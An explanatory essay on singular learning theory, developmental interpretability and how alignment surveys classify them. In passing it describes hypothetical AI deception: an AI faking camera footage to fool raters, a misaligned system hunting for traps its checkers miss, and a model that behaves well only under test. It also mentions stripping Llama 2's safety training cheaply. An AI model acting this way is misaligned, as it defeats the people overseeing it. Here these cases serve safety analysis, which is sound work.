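# Singular learning theory and developmental interpretability: what kind of alignment research they are and what standard of safety assurance they can meet

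## What are singular learning theory and developmental interpretability?

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics, built on algebraic geometry, that describes how a model learns from data when many settings of the model produce the same behaviour. Neural networks are models of this kind. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed the theory since about 2001. In 2023 a small group of alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what their designers intend, began adapting it for their field. Developmental interpretability is a newer research programme that uses the theory's measurements to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training.

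### Parameters, loss and the posterior

A neural network is a function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Engineers train it by showing it examples, scoring its predictions with a single number, the loss, and nudging every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. This method is called gradient descent. In practice, each nudge uses a small random batch of the data, and the method is then called stochastic gradient descent. A training run ends at one setting of the parameters.

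A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all the parameter settings that expresses how plausible each one is before any data arrive. For each observation, the Bayesian multiplies each setting's weight by the probability that setting gave the observation, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. With little data it spreads over a wide range of settings, and as data accumulate it concentrates on those that predict well.

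The theorems of singular learning theory are about the posterior, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. An ordinary training run produces a single point rather than a distribution. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) considers it a central open question whether the theory's geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent finds.

### Why neural networks are singular

In classical statistics, the posterior shrinks to a bell-shaped cloud around the single best parameter setting as data accumulate. This result requires two conditions, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, take from Watanabe. Different parameter settings must give different predictions, and the Fisher information matrix, which records how sharply the predictions respond to small changes in the parameters, must be positive definite everywhere, so that a small step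 in any direction measurably changes the predictions. A model is regular if it meets both conditions and singular if it fails either.

Neural networks fail both conditions. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of parameters but not the output. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. In networks built from rectified linear units (neurons that pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero for negative ones), doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. For feedforward networks of this type, *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) showed that the Fisher information matrix is degenerate at every non-trivial setting of the weights.

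Swapping and rescaling work the same way throughout parameter space, and Daniel Murfet, the mathematician whose agenda brought the theory into alignment research, finds such symmetries fairly boring. He told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that what matters is how solutions differ in the amount and kind of freedom they have. A network that solves a task with eight of its ten neurons has slack that a network using all ten lacks. This slack is called degeneracy, which means that the parameters can change without changing the input–output behaviour.

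Because no parameter in a singular model has a unique role, someone inspecting a network cannot tell from its weights alone whether it has learned what its designer intended. Watanabe draws this conclusion in a survey of his field, *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024).

### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's measure of degeneracy is the rate at which a volume shrinks. Fix a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of all the parameter settings whose loss lies within ε of the best achievable. The loss here is the average over everything the data source could produce, rather than over one training sample. Watanabe proved that as ε goes to zero,

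V(ε) ~ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a whole number, at least 1. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so that more good settings survive at any strict tolerance. Strictly speaking the prior weights the volume, but a smooth prior that is nowhere zero leaves λ and m as they are.

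Two toy models show how large the effect can be. Each has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, each between −1 and 1. One model takes two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The other passes a single input x through one neuron, multiplying it by w₁ on the way in and w₂ on the way out, so it predicts w₁w₂x. If every input has mean zero and variance one, and the correct answer is always zero, the average squared error is w₁² + w₂² for the two-input model and w₁²w₂² for the one-neuron model.

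The loss w₁² + w₂² has one minimum, at the centre of the square. The settings with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε. So λ is 1, half the number of parameters, and m is 1. When ε is one millionth, the area is about 3.1 × 10⁻⁶.

The loss w₁²w₂² is zero along both axes of the square, because it is zero whenever either weight is zero. The loss is below ε where the product of w₁ and w₂ is smaller in size than δ = √ε, and these settings form a cross along the axes. In the quarter of the square where both weights are positive, every value of w₂ qualifies when w₁ is below δ, which gives a strip of area δ. When w₁ is above δ, w₂ must stay below δ/w₁, and integrating δ/w₁ from δ to 1 gives an area of δ log(1/δ). The four quarters together have area 4δ(1 + log(1/δ)), which in terms of ε is 4√ε + 2√ε · log(1/ε). The logarithmic term dominates as ε shrinks, so λ is 1/2 and m is 2, as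 Levine also finds for this loss. With ε at one millionth, the area is about 0.032, ten thousand times that of the disc.

| Tolerance ε | Area for w₁² + w₂² | Area for w₁²w₂² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.031 | 1.32 | 42 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.22 | 710 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.032 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0041 | 130,000 |

Each hundredfold cut in the tolerance shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 and the cross's area by a factor of less than 10. Counting parameters doesn't reveal this difference, since both models have two.

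Volume matters to learning because, after n observations, the posterior gives almost no weight to settings whose average loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n. The relevant tolerance is roughly 1/n, so a million observations correspond to the third row of the table. If a large model had a disc-like region and a cross-like region that fit the data equally well, the cross would at that point hold something like ten thousand times as much of the posterior. Bayesian learning therefore favours simple solutions, where simple means having a low λ. It also favours accurate ones, and Watanabe's free energy formula gives the trade-off between the two. As data accumulate, the posterior can shift quite suddenly from a simple solution to a more complicated and more accurate one.

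In easy cases, λ is half the number of directions along which the loss rises as a square. Murfet gave Filan the example of a loss with ten parameters that is a sum of only eight squares. The loss doesn't change along the other two directions, so λ is 8/2, or 4. A direction along which the loss rises as a fourth power, which is flatter at the bottom than a parabola, adds 1/4 instead of 1/2. For a regular model with d parameters, λ is always d/2. For a singular model that can represent the truth exactly, λ is at most d/2 and often far less. Murfet and colleagues therefore treat 2λ as the effective number of parameters, even though it need not be a whole number. In terms of information, if m is 1, λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights precisely enough to halve an already small error.

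Everything so far describes a whole model. For a particular trained network, Lau and colleagues defined the local learning coefficient, which restricts the volume to a small ball around one minimum of the loss. To estimate it, they add random noise to the weights, include a term that pulls them back toward their trained values, and record how far the loss rises on average. The loss rises little where the minimum is very degenerate. Their estimates agreed with known theoretical values in deep linear networks (networks whose layers only multiply and add) of up to 100 million parameters. Ordinary networks generally have no known values to check against, so Lau and colleagues compare related networks with one another and rely less on any single estimate.

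### Watching structure form

Much interpretability research studies networks after they have been trained. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers look for circuits, groups of components that together carry out an identifiable computation, and test each guess by intervening, for instance by deleting a component's output and seeing how the predictions change. Developmental interpretability studies the training process. Researchers examine checkpoints saved from early in training to the end, and try to establish when each piece of internal structure appeared and what else changed at the same time. The field's founding statement, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), models the approach on developmental biology, which explains an organism by tracing the key steps in its development from the embryo onwards.

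Two lines of earlier work inspired the programme. The first found that induction heads, components of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it, form fairly abruptly during training. The second found that some toy networks that store more features than they have dimensions also reorganise themselves in steps. These cases led the founders to the working hypothesis that a network learns much of what it knows in distinct developmental stages, acquiring a particular structure in each, and that researchers can understand the finished network by studying the transitions between stages one at a time.

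The local learning coefficient offers a way to detect new structures as they form during training. If a new structure changes how tightly the weights are constrained, the coefficient should change when the structure forms, even if the loss curve doesn't show it. Levine describes the observed jumps as the programme's raw material, and adds that the work has so far dealt with relatively small networks and has had only preliminary validation.

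This reasoning has a gap, which the founders acknowledged in their founding statement. Watanabe's theory deals with transitions of the posterior as the sample grows. A training run is a single path through the space of weights, like the path of one particle, and physics has no notion of a phase transition for a single particle. The founders conjectured that most of the abrupt changes seen in training are nonetheless transitions in Watanabe's sense, since the same loss landscape shapes both. They also listed ways the programme could fail. Most structure might form gradually, with no marked transition. Transitions might be too frequent for anyone to pick out the important ones, or so large that each involves most of the network. The structures might also be too isolated from one another to add up to an account of the whole network.

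*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) explains how the two kinds of interpretability fit together by comparing a circuit to a machine's wiring diagram, and the local learning coefficient to a measure of how far the machine's parts can move before it does something different. People draw the wiring diagrams by hand, one task and one checkpoint at a time. The geometric measurements can be run automatically on every component and every checkpoint, but they cannot show which computation has changed. According to the paper, researchers have applied these and related measurements to language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model (a network that scores another model's answers). These models are much larger than toy models but far smaller than the largest systems in use.

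The modest hope for safety is that a detected transition would show evaluators when to inspect a network and which weights to inspect. The more ambitious hope is to halt or redirect a training run as a dangerous capability or a tendency to deceive begins to form. *SLT for AI Safety*, a 2025 post, goes further and proposes designing networks as well as interpreting them. Patterns in the training data shape the loss landscape, which shapes the course of development, which determines the algorithms that the finished network runs. If researchers could trace that chain backward even partly, they could choose training data to produce the algorithms they want. The post acknowledges that such progress would not guarantee safety on its own.

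### From Watanabe to Resolution

Watanabe defined the learning coefficient in 2001 and set out the full theory in *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009). Statisticians used some of the results to choose between models, but deep learning researchers mostly did not take them up. In 2020, Murfet and colleagues described their paper as an invitation to a theory that had made little headway in deep learning. Murfet told Filan that, as far as he knew, only Watanabe and his collaborators had ever properly studied how Bayesian learning proceeds in singular models.

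A summit held from 19 June to 1 July 2023 formally introduced the theory to alignment researchers. *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) announced a week of tutorials, streamed from the Topos Institute, followed by a week of research talks. Watanabe gave a keynote. The founding statement of developmental interpretability came out of this meeting, with a plan for six months of sanity checks on known transitions and then new measuring tools. Timaeus, a research organisation, followed in October 2023. It focused at first on the two subjects, with Murfet's agenda at its centre.

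In June 2026 much of the staff of Timaeus joined researchers from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in a new nonprofit named Sequent. Clark (2026) reported the launch in *Import AI 461*, quoting the founders' complaint that "alignment is not on track". The founding team included Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, and Murfet, who had earlier given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work at Timaeus. Two weeks after the launch, the founders changed the name to Resolution after discovering a formal verification startup also called Sequent. The new name is partly a joke about resolution of singularities, the technique of rewriting a singular shape in smooth coordinates, on which Watanabe's theorems depend.

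In July 2026, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution a grant of $160 million. Resolution receives $108 million as a base and the other $52 million only if its hiring and computing needs warrant it. By early August it had merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. The money funds what Resolution describes as a portfolio of bets, any of which could fail, including singular learning theory, game theory and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves). Resolution has since taken on a team for agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is. Its stated goal is higher confidence in alignment before anyone builds a superintelligent system, and it does not aim to prove guarantees for neural networks themselves.

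Anyone weighing this work as safety research faces two questions. The first is whether it is basic mathematics applied to everyday deep learning, or something closer to one or the other. Watanabe's theorems are general mathematics about learning from data, while the networks under study are ordinary ones that companies already train by gradient descent. The second is how strong a promise of safety such research could ever support. Its quantities are averages and limits, which describe what tends to happen. A developer may need to know that a system will not do something terrible even once, on an input nobody tried or after a training run that went wrong in an unusual way. Statistics about typical outcomes might help establish that, or they might only explain how training usually goes.

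## What do "prosaic", "foundational", "worst-case" and "average-case" mean, and how have surveys applied them?

Both questions depend on words that alignment researchers use loosely. "Prosaic" has two meanings, and "worst case" has at least four, one of which has nothing to do with guarantees. A yearly survey of safety research labelled developmental interpretability "pessimistic" in 2024 and "worst case" in 2025. Readers who misunderstand the label may expect guarantees that nobody has promised.

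### Prosaic and foundational

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, gave "prosaic" its meaning in the field in 2016. He applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can. AGI is prosaic if engineers build it without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works, by adding computing power to existing learning algorithms and adjusting the details. Prosaic AGI could still be superhuman, and Christiano had such systems in mind.

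Christiano claimed only that AGI had a better than 10% chance of arriving this way, which he thought was enough to make it the largest focus of alignment research. He argued that researchers could start at once because they could already write down roughly what a prosaic system would look like, and that missing details would hinder them less than it seemed. If the right approach depends entirely on an unknown detail, a researcher can guess its most likely value. Knowing the truth in advance would speed up the work by at most one over the probability that the guess is right, or a factor of four if that probability is one in four.

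Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early work on alignment, tended to think that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that people would first have to understand intelligence far more deeply. Agent foundations grew out of this view. The 2025 survey by Arb Research describes it as a search for philosophical clarity and mathematical formalisations of concepts such as agency, decision theory and abstraction. Its practitioners want a theory that applies to all agents, whether or not they are neural networks. They hope to use it to derive impossibility results and necessary conditions, and eventually safe designs.

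Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem cannot be solved, because the argument has to cover every way somebody might solve it. He added that a convincing case for infeasibility would be worth having, because it would mean that nobody could catch up on alignment after building prosaic AGI. The disagreement continued into the 2020s. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, praises the thinking of MIRI's former agent foundations team and reports strong scepticism toward such work in the part of the field with most of the money and jobs.

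"Prosaic" and "foundational" describe different things, although this history makes them look like opposites. "Prosaic" refers to an assumption about how people will build advanced AI. "Foundational" describes research that looks for general concepts and theorems rather than improvements to a particular system. Agent foundations looks for foundational results without making the prosaic assumption. A team that tunes a chatbot on human ratings makes the assumption but doesn't look for theorems. Research could also be both prosaic and foundational if it looked for theorems about the neural networks that companies already train.

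The second meaning of "prosaic" comes from the phrase "prosaic alignment". *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), the first edition of the yearly survey, used the phrase as a heading for methods that nudge a model by optimising its outputs, such as training on human feedback. It attributed a list of optimistic assumptions to this work, including that dangerous capabilities are harder to produce than alignment and that networks do not develop hidden goals of their own. The next edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), changed the heading to "iterative alignment" because the editors thought a category should have a name its members would accept. They added in a footnote that Christiano had used "prosaic" to describe AGI, not alignment.

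Singular learning theory counts as prosaic under one meaning but not the other. A mathematician who studies the loss landscape of a language model is working on prosaic AI in Christiano's sense, but is not doing "prosaic alignment", so the 2023 editors listed singular learning theory under "Understand learning". Christiano's sense is more useful because it leaves open what kind of research people do on today's networks.

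### Four meanings of "worst case"

Let h(x, w) equal 1 if a network with weights w does something catastrophic on input x, and 0 otherwise. An average-case claim is an upper bound on the mean of h, for example that fewer than one in a million inputs drawn from a stated distribution lead to catastrophe. The mean can also be taken over possible training sets or over a posterior on w. Three kinds of worst-case claim replace the mean with a limit that must hold in every case, and they differ in which cases they include. The fourth use of "worst-case" is not a claim about h.

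| "Worst case" over | Meaning |
|---|---|
| inputs | for a given w, h(x, w) = 0 for every x |
| models | the safety claim holds for every w that training could plausibly produce |
| data distributions | a limit on average error holds wherever the data came from |
| difficulty | the research would still help if alignment turned out to be very hard |

Inputs are the most familiar case. A system that handles a billion requests a day and fails on one in a million of them fails a thousand times a day. That figure understates the risk if somebody is looking for the failures. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) gives an example in which the AI itself looks for them. Ten clever people check a misaligned system's proposals for hidden traps, and the system probably finds a trap that all ten miss. Only a small share of the possible actions would be devastating, but that doesn't help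 because the system deliberately chooses from that share.

The worst case over models concerns which model training produces. Chance affects which solution a training run reaches, so a developer may want a claim that holds for every plausible outcome. In 2021 Christiano described a research approach with this aim. It looks for a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story in which an AI ends up strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. One such story is enough to reject a method, even if nobody knows how likely it is.

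Christiano's first example is a simple scheme for using human feedback. A network learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after a series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and the AI searches for plans whose videos would score well. In the failure story, the first network comes to model the world more accurately than the raters do. Some plans then involve gaining influence in ways the raters cannot see and using it to make the cameras show false scenes. These scenes can look better than any real future, so the AI picks one of those plans. Christiano thought this fairly likely to happen eventually, but he rejected the method simply because it was possible.

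Christiano also had a story in which giving the raters AI assistants to point out what they have missed doesn't solve the problem. In it, the network's knowledge of events off camera comes from a huge search by gradient descent, which nobody can divide into pieces small enough for the assistants to redo. The assistants therefore can't uncover what happens off camera, and the AI can still deceive the raters with its fiction.

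The stories must also withstand criticism. One story, aimed at a later proposal, described an AI that simulated the world atom by atom, including the computer running the simulation. Christiano dropped the story because this is impossible, but then found that a less extreme version caused the same problem without the contradiction.

This way of working is quick, because it is often easier to think of one failure than to describe how a method behaves in general. It also covers systems nobody has built yet. Shlegeris compares it to the approach of cryptographers, who assume that every message has an eavesdropper. They know most messages have none, but a scheme that is secure under constant eavesdropping is also secure under milder conditions.

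Even so, Christiano did not expect a proof of safety. At best, he thought, there would be convincing arguments and some years in which people tried and failed to find a plausible story of how the method could fail. Such a story always leaves out some details of the world, unlike the worst case for a graph algorithm, which a computer scientist can write down in full. Christiano put the chance of finding a method that passed this test at 25–50%.

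Shlegeris raises a good objection to demanding safety from every model that training might produce. Gradient descent does not search for misaligned AIs in the way that a misaligned AI searches for gaps in its developers' defences. If some of the networks that training could find are dangerous, the risk therefore depends on how common they are. If half of them were aligned, humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving.

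The objection matters for singular learning theory. How often training would produce a dangerous network, unlike whether one exists somewhere in weight space, is a statistical question. Answering it requires a probability distribution over weights, such as the posterior. If Shlegeris is right, a theory of typical outcomes could help assess the risk that training goes wrong, provided that its distribution resembles the one that training actually samples from. The theory would be much less useful once a misaligned network was running, because the network would then be doing the searching.

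A typical theorem in classical learning theory guarantees that, for any data distribution, a model's average error on new examples will with high probability be within a stated margin of its error on the training examples. Such a uniform bound is worst-case over data distributions but average-case over inputs, so a model that satisfies it can still fail catastrophically on a rare input.

Whether to plan for the worst case over difficulty is a strategic question, because nobody knows how hard alignment will be and researchers have to decide which possibilities to prepare for. Shlegeris supposes that the probability of success, p, follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve in the gap between the progress people have made and the progress the problem requires. The curve's slope is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0099 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same step forward raises p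 about 25 times as much at even odds. On this model, people who think disaster is unlikely should work on scenarios worse than they expect, and people who think it is likely should work on scenarios better than they expect.

Shlegeris reports a suggestion from the researcher Mary Phuong to ask separately when to believe that things will go badly and when to concentrate on the worlds where they do. Someone can have good reasons to concentrate on very hard worlds and still know nothing about what a given network will do on its worst input.

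### Ngo's grid and Kosoy's reply

The best-known attempt to sort safety research by its ambitions is a grid in *Defining alignment research* (Ngo, 2024). Ngo drew it up because sorting research by its consequences had failed. For example, training on human feedback makes a language model more obedient, but also better at carrying out tasks. Ngo proposed sorting by two features of the research itself instead.

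Ngo associates alignment research with a focus on the worst case, whereas most machine learning research improves average performance. Alignment researchers worry about misbehaviour that may be very rare and may occur mainly when a model expects nobody to notice. Ngo compares this focus to computer security, which would ideally be part of all software engineering but gets neglected unless some team makes it a priority. Testers who attack a model can find only the failures they are clever enough to provoke. Formal verification, which would prove the absence of failures, needs major breakthroughs before it can handle any interesting property of a network. Ngo's "worst case" is close to the worst case over inputs, because it concerns how a model behaves across situations.

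The other feature is whether researchers study a network's behaviour or its cognition (what goes on inside it). Ngo takes the contrast from the history of psychology. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner described language as responses to stimuli. Noam Chomsky objected that this could not explain how people handle an enormous range of sentences they have never encountered. Ngo thinks most machine learning researchers are where psychologists were in the 1950s, because they study how training data determine behaviour and pay little attention to the thinking in between. A third row, for engineering, covers work that aims to make things function without necessarily explaining them.

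| | Average-case | Pessimistic-case | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | Training on human feedback | Adversarial robustness |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Ngo counts work as alignment research to the extent that it lies near the bottom right corner, and as capabilities research to the extent that it lies near the top left. The middle column is an intermediate step, and Ngo says that where to place any subfield is inherently subjective. Eighteen months later, in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo still lists "alignment research" among the concepts that are too vague or confused for clear thinking about AGI.

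Singular learning theory is not in the grid, but it could fit in two of the cells. It could reasonably go under optimisation science, which is behaviourist and average-case, because it studies how learning selects among solutions and is built on a loss averaged over data. Ngo expects most research on optimisers to help people design better optimisers but reveal little about the models those optimisers produce. The same might well be true of a theorem about the posterior.

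Developmental interpretability fits better beside mechanistic interpretability, in the cognitivist row and the pessimistic column. Ngo's test is whether the work helps anyone understand the resulting model, and developmental interpretability aims to explain the finished network, which counts heavily in favour of the cognitivist row. Two networks that behave alike can also have different local learning coefficients, so the coefficient depends on more than behaviour. But Ji and colleagues concede that the coefficient cannot identify the computation a network has learned. A researcher who only measures it at every checkpoint therefore learns something about the network's internals but not much about its cognition. Neither the case for the cognitivist row nor the case against it puts the work in the right-hand column.

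Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician developing a theory of agents that would cover both humans and AIs, accepts the general direction of Ngo's post in her review but objects to its labels. She finds it unclear what distribution "average-case" is averaging over. A model could behave perfectly under test and badly whenever it concludes that nobody is testing it. Its failure rate would be zero on the test inputs but could be enormous on the inputs it meets in use, so whether its failures count as rare depends on the distribution chosen. Kosoy adds that failures can be rare for a systematic reason rather than through bad luck. This is true of the model in the example, and more random testing would not reveal its misbehaviour.

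Kosoy would replace "worst-case versus average-case" with "robust versus fragile". A fragile method works for people who can tolerate failures, since they can amend the system after each one until they are satisfied, while a robust method is for people who cannot tolerate even one. This avoids having to choose a distribution, but it makes the classification depend on circumstances. Using the learning coefficient to spot an unwanted structure halfway through training, then adjusting the data and trying again, is a fragile method in this sense. It could work well as long as the failures happen in the laboratory and somebody notices them. The same measurement would need to be robust if it were used to clear a system whose first serious failure would be irreversible.

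Kosoy also prefers "gears-level versus surface-level" to Ngo's contrast between cognition and behaviour, because research on a system's internals can be superficial too. For example, someone might establish that adjusting a certain setting improves performance without learning why. Precise results can also be surface-level, as with scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of data without explaining the mechanism. Singular learning theory is precise, but whether it is gears-level depends on what researchers can say about the structures behind its numbers.

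Another requirement is that research should help us understand people as well as machines, because aligning an AI means aligning it to somebody, and humans are confused about what they want. The learning coefficient is irrelevant to this requirement. Kosoy also disagrees with Ngo about the prosaic assumption. Kosoy has elsewhere praised developmental interpretability for tackling deep learning directly, but suggests in the review of Ngo's post that a different path to AI, based on better understanding from the start, might be preferable.

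### The Shallow Review's labels

The survey whose labels changed, usually called the Shallow Review, borrowed its categories from Ngo's grid. Its first edition listed singular learning theory without classifying it, and the second edition added the labels.

| Edition | Title of the entry | Approach | Target case | Estimated full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Timaeus: Developmental interpretability & singular learning theory | none given | none given | 10 |
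| 2024 | Timaeus: Developmental interpretability | cognitive | pessimistic | 10+? |
| 2025 | Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability | cognitive | worst case | 10–50 |

The third edition came out in mid-December 2025, and no 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A newer survey of expert opinion, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), sorts research by stages of work on an AI system. Its headings include risk assessment and development, and it puts verification, which means checking that a system works as specified, under development.

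The Shallow Review uses "cognitive" for work that tries to understand the algorithms inside a network. Its editors added a category that Ngo did not have, "maths/philosophy", for work that provides concepts to the other approaches. This is the survey's closest category to "foundational". The 2024 review applied both "cognitive" and "maths/philosophy" to Simplex, a group that uses a mathematical theory of prediction to interpret networks, but only "cognitive" to Timaeus, whose work draws on at least as much mathematics.

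The important label in the survey is "target case", which the 2024 editors define as "what part of the distribution over alignment difficulty" an agenda aims to help with. Arb Research repeats the definition in 2025. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning is faithful to its real reasoning, its goals are short-sighted, and dangerous capabilities are harder to produce than alignment. In the worst case, many models seek power, deceive people without having practised, hide messages in ordinary text and tamper with their own training. The pessimistic case is anything in between. Ngo's columns were about how rare a failure the research tries to prevent, whereas the survey's cases are about how difficult an alignment problem it is meant to handle.

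Inconsistent labels add to the confusion. Ngo's first column is "average-case". The 2024 editors renamed it "optimistic-case" and mentioned the change in a footnote. In 2025 the definition still uses "optimistic-case", but the entries use "average". In an entry, "average" means that the work would help if alignment turned out to be fairly easy, though a reader could easily mistake it for a statistical claim.

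The 2025 label for developmental interpretability fits this definition. The entry, *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, includes the hope of stopping deceptiveness early in training, and deceptive models belong to the survey's worst case. But the 2024 entry described almost the same hope and was labelled "pessimistic". The two entries differ more in scope, since the 2024 entry covered one organisation's agenda and the 2025 entry also lists papers by people outside it.

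Other labels moved in the opposite direction. Sparse coding, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret, went from "pessimistic" in 2024 to "average" in 2025. So did red-teaming, the practice of attacking models to expose their faults. The ambitions of all three fields are unlikely to have shifted this much in a year. The 2024 editors spent about an hour on each entry and Arb Research about two. In both editions, the authors say they are specialists in almost none of the work and call the labels their best guess. In 2025 they did ask ten friends in the field to review a draft, and then asked fifty technical researchers to look quickly at their own areas.

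Some researchers disagreed with how their work was classified. The researcher behind a 2024 entry on agent foundations told the editors that the work was "definitely not worst-case, more like pessimistic-case", and the editors corrected the entry. Ngo had used agent foundations as the central example of cognitivist worst-case research.

The survey's treatment of defences against attack shows most clearly that the target case has nothing to do with guarantees. *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)*, another 2025 entry, covers the classifiers and monitors that stop people from tricking a model into harmful behaviour. An attacker chooses the inputs, and the stated aim is to defend against known and unknown attacks, so this is worst-case work over inputs, yet the survey labels it "average case". The 2024 review, by contrast, applied "worst-case" to a security group whose results included stripping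 the safety training from a Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. That result is a useful warning about how easily people can remove such training, but showing that a model has a weakness does not guarantee anything about any system.

Arb Research's editors note in their descriptions when researchers hope for guarantees. One entry covers attempts to prove that a safety process would work in the limit of enough data, training and network capacity. Another covers a project to predict a network's extreme behaviour from mechanistic explanations, which could in time yield alignment methods that are "worst-case certified". The entry on developmental interpretability doesn't mention guarantees.

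Arb Research also lists Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, two leading figures in developmental interpretability, under data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to particular training examples. That entry has the labels "behavioural" and "average". Across the two editions, then, work by the same people has received all three target-case labels. The "worst case" label reflects a guess, made in a couple of hours, that developmental interpretability is preparing for a world in which alignment is very hard. It is not evidence that the research yields worst-case guarantees, over inputs or over models.

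## Is this foundational mathematics applied to prosaic deep learning?

Calling this work foundational mathematics applied to prosaic deep learning implies that researchers are looking for general theorems, and that the theorems concern the networks companies already train. Four questions can test this description. Which systems is the work about? How much of it would still apply if people built advanced AI from something other than neural networks? Is its goal a new way of building AI, or better control of the current way? Do its researchers count theorems or measurements on real models as progress? The answers differ for the mathematics, the measuring tools and the alignment agenda.

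### The argument from training data

The alignment agenda is about ordinary neural networks, because its central argument starts from how companies align them today. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that most current alignment methods work by changing what a model learns from. Instruction tuning adds examples of requests with good responses, training on human feedback adds people's preferences between answers, and constitutional AI adds judgements based on a list of written principles. All of these methods shape a network's values indirectly. Engineers choose the data, the data shape the network's internal structure, and the structure determines how the network behaves in new situations. The paper argues that if alignment works this way, researchers need to understand each of these steps.

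Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, describes alignment methods as capability methods with different data. For example, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, produces a reasoning model when an automatic checker marks its answers to mathematics problems, and a better-behaved assistant when the rewards come from people's preferences. Hoogland also explains why the agenda concentrates on data rather than on architecture, the way a network's parts connect. Training one architecture on different data sets produces completely different models, whereas different architectures trained on the same data often form very similar internal representations. The evidence for that similarity is mixed. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, review many examples of it but warn that the result depends heavily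 on how researchers measure similarity.

Data shape the loss landscape almost by definition, because the loss is an average over examples. Changing the examples raises the loss at some settings of the weights, lowers it at others, and can alter the learning coefficient at any minimum. The reason networks learn some patterns before others is less obvious, but strong patterns tend to come first. Deep linear networks learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs earliest. Small language models learn pairs of adjacent words, then longer phrases, then induction and the matching of nested brackets.

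Singular learning theory enters at the next link, between the landscape and the structure that training finds. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine two solutions to one alignment problem. One is aligned but complicated. The other is a misaligned shortcut, with a slightly higher loss and a lower learning coefficient. By Watanabe's free energy formula, leaving out its smaller terms, the posterior prefers the shortcut as long as

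n / log n < (λ_aligned − λ_shortcut) / (L_shortcut − L_aligned)

where n is the number of examples and L is the loss. Suppose the coefficients differ by 10 and the losses by 0.001. The right-hand side is then 10,000, and the posterior prefers the shortcut until n reaches about 117,000. A data set could therefore specify the intended behaviour perfectly and still produce something else, simply because it was too small.

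This step has two weak points. First, the formula describes Bayesian learning, and Wang and Murfet acknowledge in *Patterning* (2026) that it is still a hypothesis that gradient descent favours the same solutions. Second, the argument needs misaligned shortcuts to be simpler than the intended behaviour. That is plausible, since human values are full of exceptions that a rough rule can ignore while fitting most of the training examples, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues do not measure how complex aligned behaviour is.

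The last link is from structure to generalisation, which is how a network behaves on inputs it has not seen. Wang and Murfet studied transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, that had learned to classify strings of brackets. Some checked that the brackets nested correctly, while others only checked for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both algorithms scored perfectly on the training data, but they give different answers for a string such as ")(". A deceptive model would pose the same problem with far more at stake. Tests that resemble the training data cannot distinguish between such models, which is why the agenda's researchers look inside them.

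Someone could object that engineers built today's models with almost no theory and might go on aligning them in the same way. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer that engineers developed the steam engine by tinkering, but boilers exploded as pressures rose, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. Hoogland's more detailed account of this history supports the objection. After a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich in 1817 and killed ten people, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, two to five decades before the theory arrived. This history suggests that theory will eventually help, but not that safety has to wait for it. The case for theory would be stronger if we could not learn from the first serious AI accident.

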